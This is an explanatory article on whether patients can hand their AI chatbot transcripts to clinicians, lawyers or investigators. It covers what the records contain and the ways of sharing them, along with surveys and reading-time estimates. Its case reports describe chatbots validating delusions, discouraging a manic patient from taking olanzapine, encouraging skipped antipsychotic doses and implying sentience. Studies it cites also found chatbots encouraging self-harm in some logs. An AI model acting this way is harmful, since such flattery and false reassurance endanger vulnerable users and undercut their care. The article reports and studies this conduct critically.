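# Should patients be able to hand their AI conversation records to professionals?

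## What an AI conversation record is and how it can be handed over

The companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT store users' conversations. Much of this text concerns health. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for health advice each week, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (July 2026). A transcript is the stored text of a conversation, with its dates and times where these survive. Patients might want to give their transcripts to the professionals who treat them, represent them or investigate what happened to them. Whether they should be able to is partly a medical question and partly a legal one, and much of the answer depends on technical details.

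In an invented but ordinary case, a man in his thirties has slept badly since the spring. For seven weeks he has typed to a chatbot most nights, at first about caffeine and screens, later about debts, and lately about whether anyone would mind if he did not wake up. He has told nobody else. At a fifty-minute appointment, a psychiatrist asks when his low mood began. He says about two weeks ago, and believes it, but his own timestamped messages, still on his phone, put it at five weeks.

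### What the record contains

His record is mainly what he typed and what the chatbot replied, usually with times. It may also include files he uploaded, such as a photograph of a blood test or a letter from the bank. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 41% of US adults who had used AI for health information in the past year had uploaded personal medical material such as test results or doctors' notes. Deleting a chat does not delete a separately saved file, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Retention means how long a company keeps conversations, including after the user deletes them.

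Other parts of the record shape the replies without appearing in them. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two ChatGPT memory settings. One covers details that the user has asked it to remember. The other lets ChatGPT draw on past chats, and OpenAI notes that what it derives from them can change over time. Suppose the man mentioned in April that his brother had died. ChatGPT may draw on that in a June reply without saying so, and a psychiatrist who reads only the June conversation would not see the reason for the reply. If he then turns the second setting off, OpenAI schedules the remembered information for deletion within 30 days but leaves the original chats in place, so a transcript can remain after some of the information that shaped it has been deleted.

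Custom instructions, the standing requests that a user writes once and that apply to every chat, matter even more to a reader. If the man had used them to tell the assistant to be blunt and to stop telling him to see a doctor, seven weeks of replies that never mention a doctor would mean something quite different. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* states that people who open a shared link do not see these instructions. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* states that a data export includes them and that a change to them affects only later conversations. Two chats a month apart may therefore have run under different instructions.

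The text does not show the company's hidden instructions to the model, the chats the patient deleted, or what he did after he put the phone down.

### Five ways of handing it over

The simplest way is for the man to find the night he has in mind on his phone and show the psychiatrist the screen. He keeps the only copy and can stop at any time. The psychiatrist is left with her memory and whatever she writes in her notes, which he does not control. Showing the screen is impractical for reading all seven weeks of messages.

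A patient can send screenshots or pasted text for a professional to keep. The patient cannot take these copies back, and the professional or their clinic decides where to store them. Choosing what to include protects the patient but limits what the copy can prove, as does the fact that anyone can crop an image or retype a line. Pasted text also often loses its timestamps and attachments.

A shared link is a web address that shows a copy of one conversation to whoever opens it. The copy stays on the company's servers, and the man can delete the link but has little other control. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, anyone who has the link can view the conversation or pass the link on, and the user cannot set an expiry date. A recipient who replies to the shared conversation gets a copy in their own history, which remains even if the sender deletes the original link. OpenAI advises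 against sharing sensitive content this way. According to its *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, locking a chat does not disable an existing link, so the user has to delete the link separately. Links are also anonymous by default, which is good for privacy but means that a clinic cannot tell from the page alone whose conversation it is. The terms can also change. In April 2025, OpenAI's help page still offered users a way to let search engines index a shared link, but Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* later reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the option.

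An export is a file of a user's stored conversations that the company produces at the user's request. It is the most complete copy a patient can make, but it usually contains far more than a psychiatrist needs. Conversations about insomnia may be mixed with recipes, work emails and details of a sister's divorce. Whoever receives the file keeps all of it permanently. The patient can cut it down first, but then the recipient has to trust that he cut it fairly. Selective disclosure addresses this problem by releasing part of a record in a way that lets the recipient check that part against the original. It typically uses a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes.

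In a directed transfer, the company sends the record straight to a recipient the patient names. The patient never handles the text, so nobody can suspect them of editing it. But they may not see exactly what is sent, and the recipient then has a lasting copy governed by its own rules. Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, moves records in the opposite direction, from the patient's medical file into the chatbot.

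### Who receives it, and what they may ask

A clinician wants the patient's history. In *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the literature on psychiatric patients and chatbots, Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) advise clinicians to ask what the patient typed as well as what the chatbot concluded, "since the prompt frequently contains the diagnosis". A few well-chosen pages may be enough for this, because the patient is in the room and can explain the gaps.

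A lawyer needs more, including the parts the client would rather leave out. If the man sues his employer over the debts and the sleeplessness, the case may reach discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents from the other and from third parties. His lawyer will want to read the record of his worst night before the other side does. She will also want to know whether any of the record is covered by privilege, a rule that lets a person keep certain confidential communications, such as those with a lawyer or therapist, out of evidence. Material prepared for the litigation may count as work product, which US courts partly protect from the other side.

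Investigators are police officers, regulators and coroners (officials who inquire into unexplained deaths). They may have to rely on the record when the person who wrote it is a suspect or is dead. So they care most about completeness and authentication, which means showing a court that evidence is what its presenter says it is. A screenshot may be close to useless to them, even if it would satisfy a psychiatrist.

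Arguments about handing over AI conversation records tend to conflate three separate questions. The first is whether a patient may share his transcript. He can ordinarily show his own conversations to his own doctor, though passages about other people call for some care.

A patient's freedom to share a record is of little use if the company has already deleted the text or releases it in a form that no clinic can open. Two legal rights bear on whether the company must make sharing possible. A right of access entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. Data portability also entitles them to receive the data in a reusable, machine-readable form and pass it to someone else.

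A court can sometimes demand a patient's AI conversation records. It can also impose a preservation duty, a legal obligation not to destroy possible evidence, though expected litigation may create this duty before any order. A psychiatrist has no such power, but a patient who wants treatment may find it hard to refuse the psychiatrist's request. A law could consistently require companies to provide exports and forbid insurers or employers to ask for them. People who oppose a right to share often have such demands in mind, while people who favour it are usually thinking of patients whose accounts have been locked or deleted.

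### How many people have such a record, and how many tell nobody

In the KFF poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, including 28% of those aged 18 to 29. Only 42% of these users said they had followed up with a mental health professional, so many had no appointment at which to show their AI conversations. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. It also found that 18% of all adults used them for health information they were uncomfortable talking about, which patients are least likely to bring up unprompted.

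The most widely cited figure on how many people tell no one that they have asked a chatbot for mental health advice comes from McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*. In November 2025 they invited 1,727 members of a standing US survey panel aged 12 to 21, and 1,009 responded. After weighting, 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for such advice, or about 8.2 million young people. Of these, 63.3% had told no one, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult.

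The question asked broadly about advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which covers stress before exams as well as a suicidal crisis. The 63.3% rests on a small group, since the paper's statistical models include just 184 users. The published results also put physicians in one category with parents and teachers, so they don't show how many young patients didn't tell their doctors. McBain and colleagues did find that users were more likely than others to have talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, which means many had an occasion to mention the chatbot.

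Use has probably grown, but it is hard to say by how much. McBain and colleagues compare their 19.2% with 13.1% in what they call a 2024 survey, and describe a rise of almost half in a year. But the team's earlier paper, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, dates its fieldwork to February and March 2025, some eight or nine months before the later survey. The earlier survey also drew on a second panel and asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous, but not stressed.

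*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports a much lower figure for England. In a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students, only 2.7% said they used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those were also getting help from friends, family or services. Younger respondents and a narrower idea of "support" may explain part of the gap with the US figure, but the gap is still large, so one in five should not be treated as a constant.

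Psychologists report the same behaviour among their patients. In April 2026, the American Psychological Association invited more than 22,000 licensed US psychologists to take a survey and got 1,242 responses, a completion rate of 6.3%. Its release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, reports that 39% of respondents had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, and 35% said patients were using it as an additional mental health professional. Kahlon and colleagues give the self-diagnosis figure as 30% instead of 39%. They also write that 77% of the psychologists had treated patients who used AI for mental health support, but the release's "more than three-quarters" covers a broader group, including patients who talked in therapy about using chatbots for friendship or intimate relationships. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists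 say their patients use AI* correctly gives 77% as the share of psychologists whose patients use AI at all, and notes that the survey cannot show how common such use is in the general population.

All these percentages are shares of psychologists. A psychologist who has met only one self-diagnosing patient among many adds as much to the 39% as one who meets them daily. With so low a response rate, psychologists who had relevant experiences to report may well have been more willing to answer. They also could not report on patients who kept quiet.

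*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) reports on 276 chatbot users from the Belgian public, recruited through open calls. Of the 111 who were in psychological treatment at the time, 64% had not told their therapist about the conversations. Among those whose treatment had ended, 88.4% had not, though some may have finished therapy before they first used a chatbot. Because the participants were volunteers, the percentages do not describe Belgians in general.

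Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in the Polish survey *Generative AI use before medical visits*, recruited 1,044 adults through social media, 519 of whom had used AI before a medical visit. When asked whether they had told the physician, 82.5% answered no. The researchers did not confirm that the visits took place, and they decline to call this a rate of concealment. Among the 235 who answered no and had never skipped a visit on an AI's advice, 86.4% feared a negative reaction from the physician and 74.9% did not want to undermine the physician's authority, and a better export function would not address either concern. Kahlon and colleagues found no validated screening question for AI use. They suggest that clinicians first mention that many people use these tools, then ask whether the patient has tried one and invite the patient to bring the prompts and replies to a later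 session.

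## What clinicians have learned from patients' transcripts

A transcript has care value if it gives a clinician information that changes an assessment or treatment and that the patient would not have provided. The timestamps on the sleepless man's messages show that his low mood began five weeks ago rather than two, which he could not have told his psychiatrist himself. But the usual minimum for diagnosing depression is two weeks, so the correction may change nothing. His messages about not waking up could change his treatment a great deal, unless he had already told her about them.

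Clinicians have published only a few cases in which they saw the patient's AI chats, and nearly all involve psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (a dangerously elevated, sleepless and overconfident state). Patients with these illnesses often give unreliable accounts, so a written record should be especially useful.

### A manic patient's transcript

The most detailed case is in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026). A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department with his partner and a friend. About a week earlier, he had taken psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He had since slept about five hours in six nights. He spoke fast, jumped between ideas, and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected and had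 some link with AI that deserved study. He was intensely preoccupied with ChatGPT, which he said he was using for "post-psychedelic integration".

He told the staff that the chatbot had affirmed his spiritual awakening and encouraged him to contact an academic in AI and neuroscience. His partner described long, emotionally intense exchanges that seemed to feed his beliefs. When doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic that also treats mania, he declined it and cited the chatbot's advice. The doctors judged him unable to make a sound decision about admission and detained him under the Mental Health Act, which in England and Wales permits up to 28 days of compulsory assessment and treatment.

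On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine. The team also gave him sleeping tablets and psychology sessions, and taught him about the limits of health information from AI. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Shah and Morrin liken this to shielding an agitated patient from harsh noise or light, and acknowledge that it restricted his right to receive information. Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas receded. He then spent six weeks as a voluntary patient in a private unit. He arrived there in a milder manic state and refused olanzapine. The doctors found him capable of making that choice and stopped the drug, and he recovered without it.

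The man gave Shah and Morrin the transcript of a conversation that began after he had taken the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department awaiting detention. When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT replied that it usually involves a loss of insight, then added, "But you're here, checking in, wanting care," treating his presence in hospital as a sign that he was well. When he asked why he was there, it said that people who lacked the context of his "inner awakening" could mistake it for mania or psychosis. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine and recommended supplements to "support your body's chemistry". It also assured him that its answers were correct for his situation.

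The patient and his partner did not mention some of what is in the transcript. ChatGPT told him not to leave his job without a plan, to get enough sleep and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. It agreed that he had created a parallel universe, but only in the sense that his perception had shifted. These passages make the chatbot seem less consistently reckless, but they add little to what was known about the patient.

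The case is weak evidence that transcripts improve care. The staff learned the facts that shaped his treatment (the drugs, the sleeplessness, the delusions and his refusal of olanzapine on a chatbot's advice) from him, his companions and their own examination. Shah and Morrin write that his care involved assessing the chatbot's role through "patient and collateral history", or what he and the people close to him reported. They describe no decision that the transcript changed. A doctor who had read the reply about mania could perhaps have answered its argument directly when recommending olanzapine, but Shah and Morrin do not report anyone doing so.

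They also say they cannot determine whether, or how much, the chatbot contributed to his illness. They consider the drugs a likelier cause, and lack of sleep can bring on mania too. They found no request in the transcript for the chatbot to be so supportive, but they note that "such behaviour may have been elicited in a separate chat" that they never saw. Elsewhere they call the transcript complete, which must mean they had all of one conversation. Custom instructions or saved memories could also have shaped the replies.

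After recovering, the man wrote that he had come to trust AI after years of reliable use at home and at work. During the episode he became attached to the chatbot and ignored his family, friends and doctors. When he later put the same prompt to a different language model, it suggested that he speak to a doctor or other health professional. He hoped his story would raise awareness and help clinicians and researchers protect others, and the transcript has probably done more for that than it did for his own treatment.

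### When the patient cannot or will not say

Some patients are too ill to give a history. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

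This log comes closer to being useful for care, because the girl could hardly have given this history herself and it contained clues to where some of her beliefs had come from. But Aquilina does not report that it changed her treatment. The doctors still ran extensive physical tests, which found no underlying illness, and gave her olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of intensive treatment at home. She had a depressive episode about two months after she first came to hospital and was eventually diagnosed with bipolar disorder. She also had a family history of mood disorder, probably had a viral infection and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

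The times on her messages might have been more useful than the words. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to the chatbot, and lost sleep can trigger mania or be an early sign of it. A dated log could show when the late nights began, although Aquilina does not mention anyone using it this way.

A log can also show how far the patient led the conversation. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) reviewed the chats of a 26-year-old woman who had come to believe that her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. She had barely slept and was taking prescribed stimulants. She urged ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy" to help her find him. It warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. The psychiatrists concluded from the logs that the chatbot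 had played a "facilitating or mediating role" in her delusions. They probably could not have judged this from her memory of two sleepless nights.

She relapsed three months later, after stopping her antipsychotic, restarting the stimulants and losing sleep while travelling. She was still using ChatGPT heavily, but this time the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that this fits the view that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal. She recovered on the antipsychotic cariprazine both times.

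Karthik Sarma, one of her psychiatrists, described three ways heavy chatbot use might relate to psychosis in an article from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026). It might be a symptom, just as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, though the showers do not cause the mania. It might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an illness to which the person was already susceptible. A transcript full of frantic messages sent at four in the morning would be consistent with any of the three.

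*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He initially reported taking no medicines or supplements. In fact, after consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months replacing table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic. His doctors worked out the likely cause from his blood chemistry and discussions with poison specialists, and he told them about the salt only as he improved. They never saw his chat history, which might have pointed them to bromide on the first day. It would also have shown what ChatGPT told him, which Eichenberger and colleagues say they will never know for certain. But the man was so suspicious that he distrusted the water the staff offered him, and he might well have refused to hand over his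 phone.

The clearest example of chatbot information changing a treatment involved no transcript. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (2026), Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who had improved little after six weeks on the antipsychotic paliperidone. The team learned what it needed from his own account, which he gave after a peer-support worker gained his trust. He spent hours each day with a chatbot he called Noah, which had endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. With his agreement and his parents', the team switched him to long-acting injections. His delusions became less intense over about three months, and he grew disappointed with the chatbot for misleading him. The safety plan he agreed with the team included deleting his chat history, which would also have removed the record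 of what the chatbot had said.

A patient's account sometimes supplies what a transcript lacks. Kahlon and colleagues describe the published case of a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia who asked ChatGPT for routine advice about safety at home. He came to believe its generic answers were warnings meant for him, stopped his antipsychotic and relapsed. A clinician who read those answers without hearing how he understood them would probably have found nothing wrong.

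### What clinicians' notes leave out

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee who had received behavioural health care. They searched progress notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related keywords and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes, discarded incidental matches, and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three categories.

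| Category | What the notes described | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 |
| AI-related psychotic content | A delusion involving AI, with no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 |
| Neutral | Ordinary use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 3 |

The 28 patients with AI psychosis were further divided by the chatbot's role. In 18 cases the chatbot was an "amplifier", which worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six it was the object of the delusion, and in three it was a catalyst that set off symptoms in someone previously healthy. One case fitted no category. No cases were classed as "coauthor", the category for chatbots that had developed a harmful story with the patient through repeated exchanges.

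The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care at the centre. The rate among patients with psychosis must be higher, because most people who receive mental health care are not psychotic. Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate converges with OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI's figure is about five times as large, and it includes users with these signs whether or not the chatbot made their condition worse.

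A keyword search also finds chatbot use only if the patient mentioned it and the clinician wrote it down. Bergson and colleagues list this kind of bias among their limitations, and it appears to be severe. In more than three years of notes, they found only 17 patients with psychotic disorders for their neutral category, which covers ordinary chatbot use. About half of Americans now use chatbots, according to a Pew survey that Kahlon and colleagues cite. The more likely explanation for the low count seems to be that clinicians rarely record AI use unless it looks like part of the problem, although people with psychosis may use chatbots less.

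The high share of first episodes may have a similar explanation. Clinicians tend to take their fullest history when they first meet a patient, so they may be more likely to hear about a chatbot then. Bergson and colleagues instead suggest that people early in a psychotic illness are especially vulnerable to harmful AI interactions.

The method may also explain the absence of "coauthor" cases. A note might record that a patient spends every night on ChatGPT and thinks it confirms his mission, which is enough for a rater to call the chatbot an amplifier. But the rater would need the messages themselves to find out who first suggested the mission and who added to it. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs.

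### Logs from nineteen people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people's 4,761 conversations with chatbots. The researchers collected logs through a survey, run between September 2025 and January 2026, for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They advertised it on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred some participants. The final sample excludes logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions.

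The team wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as suicidal thoughts or a claim that the chatbot is sentient. There were too many messages to code by hand, so they used a version of Google's Gemini 3 to score each one, with the three messages before it as context. In a sample of 560, the model's scores matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

By this measure, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and gave grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they otherwise did.

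Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The researchers confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages flagged as violent. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of those cases, and the paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33.3%. The number of false alarms would be a problem for any clinic that wants software to read its patients' transcripts. Moore and colleagues recommend their tool only for broad statistics or for filtering messages before a person reads them, and say that it cannot tell delusional logs from others.

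The participants had come to harm, recognised it, kept their logs and been willing to share them, or had relatives who did so. The researchers then excluded anyone whose logs showed no delusions. Their percentages therefore do not measure how often chatbots behave this way with users in general. The study also had no comparison group, and chatbots may flatter people just as much in harmless conversations. Moore and colleagues had little information about diagnoses or later health, so they could not link patterns in the messages to what happened to each person.

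Much of the other research draws on the same community. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models how users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs, also used logs from 19 people, recruited through the Human Line Project and media contacts. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 185 real-world cases, and one of its authors belongs to the project. These papers may not be independent.

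Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) have since used the logs to test newer chatbots. In *DelusionEval*, they had current models reply in turn to each user message in 589 conversation excerpts from 18 participants. Every model produced fewer delusional and sycophantic replies than the original chatbots had. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the researchers had deliberately chosen passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, gave delusional replies only 50.3% of the time when they ran it again, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts.

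Longer histories made several behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failure to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A clinician therefore cannot find out what a patient was told by typing the same question into a new chat. Eichenberger and colleagues tried this with an older version of ChatGPT, which suggested bromide as a replacement for chloride without a specific health warning. That result makes the patient's story more plausible but does not show what the patient was originally told. For the same reason, a single page of a long transcript can be hard to interpret without the pages before it.

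Long transcripts are also hard to anonymise. *DelusionEval* released only passages of up to about 20 messages, because its team could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones.

### Asking about chatbots and asking to see the chats

Most professional advice concerns asking patients about AI. In a short JAMA Psychiatry article, *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, Saba and Weeks (2026) argue that talking with patients about their AI use is essential and that clinicians already have the skills to do it. They suggest asking what the patient found helpful, unhelpful or problematic, and offering to explain the risks, including privacy risks.

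Shaddy Saba, a social work researcher at New York University, went further in an NPR interview, Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?*. He suggested prompting clients to bring the conversations themselves into therapy, "in increasing detail", and said these conversations could hold "a treasure trove of information". Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said the article's recommendations fit well with the association's advice from November 2025.

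The information they have in mind is more ordinary than the material in the psychosis cases. Wright gives the example of a client who discusses marital problems with a chatbot to avoid a difficult conversation with their spouse. The psychiatrist Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, says people often tell chatbots things they cannot tell others for fear of judgement. These may include suicidal thoughts, and a therapist who learned of them only from a transcript would have good reason to change the treatment. But the patient has to agree to show the transcript, and someone willing to do that might have been willing to answer a direct question. Some people may find it easier to hand over a phone than to say the words aloud, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

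Other advice is limited to asking patients about their AI use. Shah and Morrin suggest asking which models patients use, how often and for what purpose, and how this affects their work and relationships. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas propose a brief screen covering daily hours, secrecy and reliance on chatbots for emotional support. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* covers use, reasons, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. A clinician could explore all of these without reading any messages, though heavy users may underestimate their hours. Even a basic follow-up question is useful, because a patient who says they "talk to AI" may mean anything from venting to disclosing a crisis, as epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) notes in summarizing a journal article.

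Jordan Dale, a physician and the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, wants to see patients' chats in general medicine too. Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, reports that he asks patients to walk him through their exchanges with AI tools, which they can do without exporting them. When a tool had given one patient a different diagnosis, Dale looked at the questions the patient had typed and found that the patient had not included their full list of medications. A doctor would ordinarily ask about medications anyway, so Dale learned little about the illness from the chat. But he did learn why the patient had arrived with another diagnosis, which could matter if the patient would otherwise have rejected his.

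No published study appears to have tested whether patients do better when clinicians read their transcripts. Kahlon and colleagues describe even the simpler advice to assess patients' chatbot use, and restrict it where necessary, as expert opinion "not yet shown to improve psychiatric outcomes".

UCSF and Stanford University have planned a study that will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. UCSF announced in January 2026 that the study would begin later that year. Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that could predict an acute crisis and that companies might use to restrict access or alert a child's parents. The study could show whether transcripts contain warning signs. To learn whether patients benefit when clinicians read them, researchers would also need to compare patients whose clinicians read the transcripts with similar patients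 whose clinicians only asked careful questions.

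## What a clinician takes on by accepting a transcript

Someone has to read a transcript before it can inform a patient's care, and the reading time is easy to estimate. Suppose the sleepless man exports his seven weeks of chats and brings his psychiatrist a file of 4,000 messages, half of them his, which is about forty exchanges a night.

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,155 conversations between volunteers and 20 AI models. The median user message was 13 tokens long, or about 10 English words, and the median reply was 561 tokens, or about 420 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute.

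| What the psychiatrist reads | Words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 messages | 861,000 | 60 hours |
| All 4,000 messages, if replies average only 150 tokens | 244,500 | 17 hours |
| Only the 2,000 messages he typed | 19,500 | 82 minutes |

The volunteers were doing ten-minute tasks such as planning a trip. A man typing about his debts may write more and get shorter replies, but even with replies of 150 tokens the log would take more than two working days to read. Many real logs are longer. Of the 19 that Moore and colleagues analysed, the shortest had 125 messages, the middle one had 12,062 and the longest had 121,415. At the median message lengths, the middle one would take about 180 hours to read.

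The psychiatrist could manage to read only the patient's messages, which would show her what he had asked. But she would not find out what the chatbot had told him, and a message like "yes, go on" means little without the reply before it.

### Excerpts, joint reading and machine summaries

The man could choose the pages himself. He knows which nights were worst, and ten pages take about twenty minutes to read. But his choice will reflect how he sees his illness. A patient who is ashamed of drinking may leave it out, and a manic patient may bring only the pages that praise his ideas. Even an honest excerpt can mislead if it starts twenty messages after he asked the chatbot to play a character. Technical checks may be able to show that nobody altered an excerpt, but not that the missing pages were irrelevant. The psychiatrist can limit the problem by asking for everything from a particular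 night or week as well as the passages the man picks.

The clinician and patient could also read the transcript together. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, an article on the clinical risks of chatbots, suggests that clinicians consider reviewing chat excerpts with patients to understand how the chatbot reinforced their beliefs. The patient can then explain what he meant and how he took the replies, which the text often does not reveal. Jin and colleagues asked participants to record privately why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. One participant had patiently answered a chatbot's series of questions about anxiety. Three leading models, given only the conversation, predicted that the participant would patiently answer again. But the participant had privately noted that the chatbot was always asking questions, and complained about it in the next message.

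Joint reading is slow, though. If the two of them read silently for a whole fifty-minute appointment, they would get through about 28 exchanges, fewer than he has in one night, and have no time left to discuss them. Joint reading therefore works best for a few pages, and the patient still decides which ones.

A machine can summarise the whole file in minutes, but the summary may leave out the one line that matters. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, only about one message in 5,700 expressed suicidal thoughts. In a random sample of 280 messages, the model they used missed 6 of the 25 in which human raters had found one of the behaviours under study, and it flagged 30 that the raters had not. These errors cover all the behaviours studied, not just suicidal thoughts, and the model ran with its reasoning turned off, so a stronger one may do better. The researchers also warn that people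 use euphemisms for suicide and that the model had trouble telling role-play from sincere statements.

The file format can also cause omissions. ChatGPT exports each conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch wherever the user edited a message or asked for another reply. Moore and colleagues had to pick one branch to get a readable conversation. If the man typed something alarming and then reworded it, a summary built from one branch could leave out his first version.

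A summary can also make a patient sound more consistent than he was. Wallace, in *Every Mental Health Practice Needs a Position on Clients’ Use of AI*, cites a warning from Martin Paulus and John Torous that language models can drop details, add unsupported ones and turn contradictory statements into a plausible story. If the man wrote on Monday that he was fine and on Tuesday that he was not, his psychiatrist needs to know both.

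Such software is probably safest when used to find pages that a person then reads in the original. The patient should agree to this first. *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* states that clinicians must tell clients whenever they use AI in treatment, explain how it stores and analyses clients' data, and let them opt out. A clinician who pasted the file into a consumer chatbot would also be sharing it with another company.

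### Entry into the medical record

If the psychiatrist looks at the man's phone and writes that his low mood began five weeks ago, only her note enters the record. If she keeps his file, whether it becomes part of the record depends on what she does with it. The closest US guidance is *Designated Record Set*, a 2008 practice brief from AHIMA, the professional association for people who manage health records. The brief covers personal health records that patients bring in.

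The brief distinguishes the designated record set from the legal health record. The designated record set includes the information a provider uses to make decisions about a patient, who has a right to see it, copy it and ask for corrections. The legal health record is the provider's official account of the care it gave. A document from the patient joins the designated record set once someone uses it to make a decision about care. The brief generally keeps such documents out of the legal health record because the provider cannot vouch for how they were made, but it acknowledges an opposing view that anything a clinician relied on belongs there.

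If the dated messages change the man's diagnosis, they belong in the designated record set. The status of the thousands of others is unclear, and according to the brief, it can be hard to tell whether anyone used a record that nobody had asked for. Practice varies because the rules generally leave providers to define the set, as AHIMA (2021) has complained. State law can also add to the set. The law firm Epstein Becker Green cites a Colorado statute that makes medical information transmitted during telemedicine part of the patient's record, which might cover a transcript sent during a video appointment.

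Once the transcript is in the record, other clinicians treating the man can generally see it without his written permission, and his insurer may see what it needs to settle a claim. The clinic may also have to give it to a court. According to the 2008 brief, a clinic must produce any outside records it holds that a subpoena covers, however the clinic labels them.

The most direct advice on limiting this exposure comes from the personal newsletter of Wallace, a mental health technology adviser trained in clinical psychology. He advises clinicians to have a clinical reason for looking at a transcript, read only what they need, and note its significance without copying long passages into the record. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* gives a four-sentence sample note that does this without quoting any messages. The note covers how long the patient uses ChatGPT each day,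 what for, and whether it has affected their beliefs, treatment or functioning. AHIMA's brief advises clinics to promptly return or destroy material that they did not request or did not use. However, a clinic that expects a lawsuit should not destroy anything, because it may have a duty to preserve the material.

### Which copy the privacy law protects

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protects the clinic's copy of the transcript, even though the man first typed the words to a chatbot. The law's definition of health information, which The HIPAA Journal quotes, includes information about a person's health that a provider collects from that person. But HIPAA may not apply to some providers, such as therapists who take only private payment and never bill insurers electronically.

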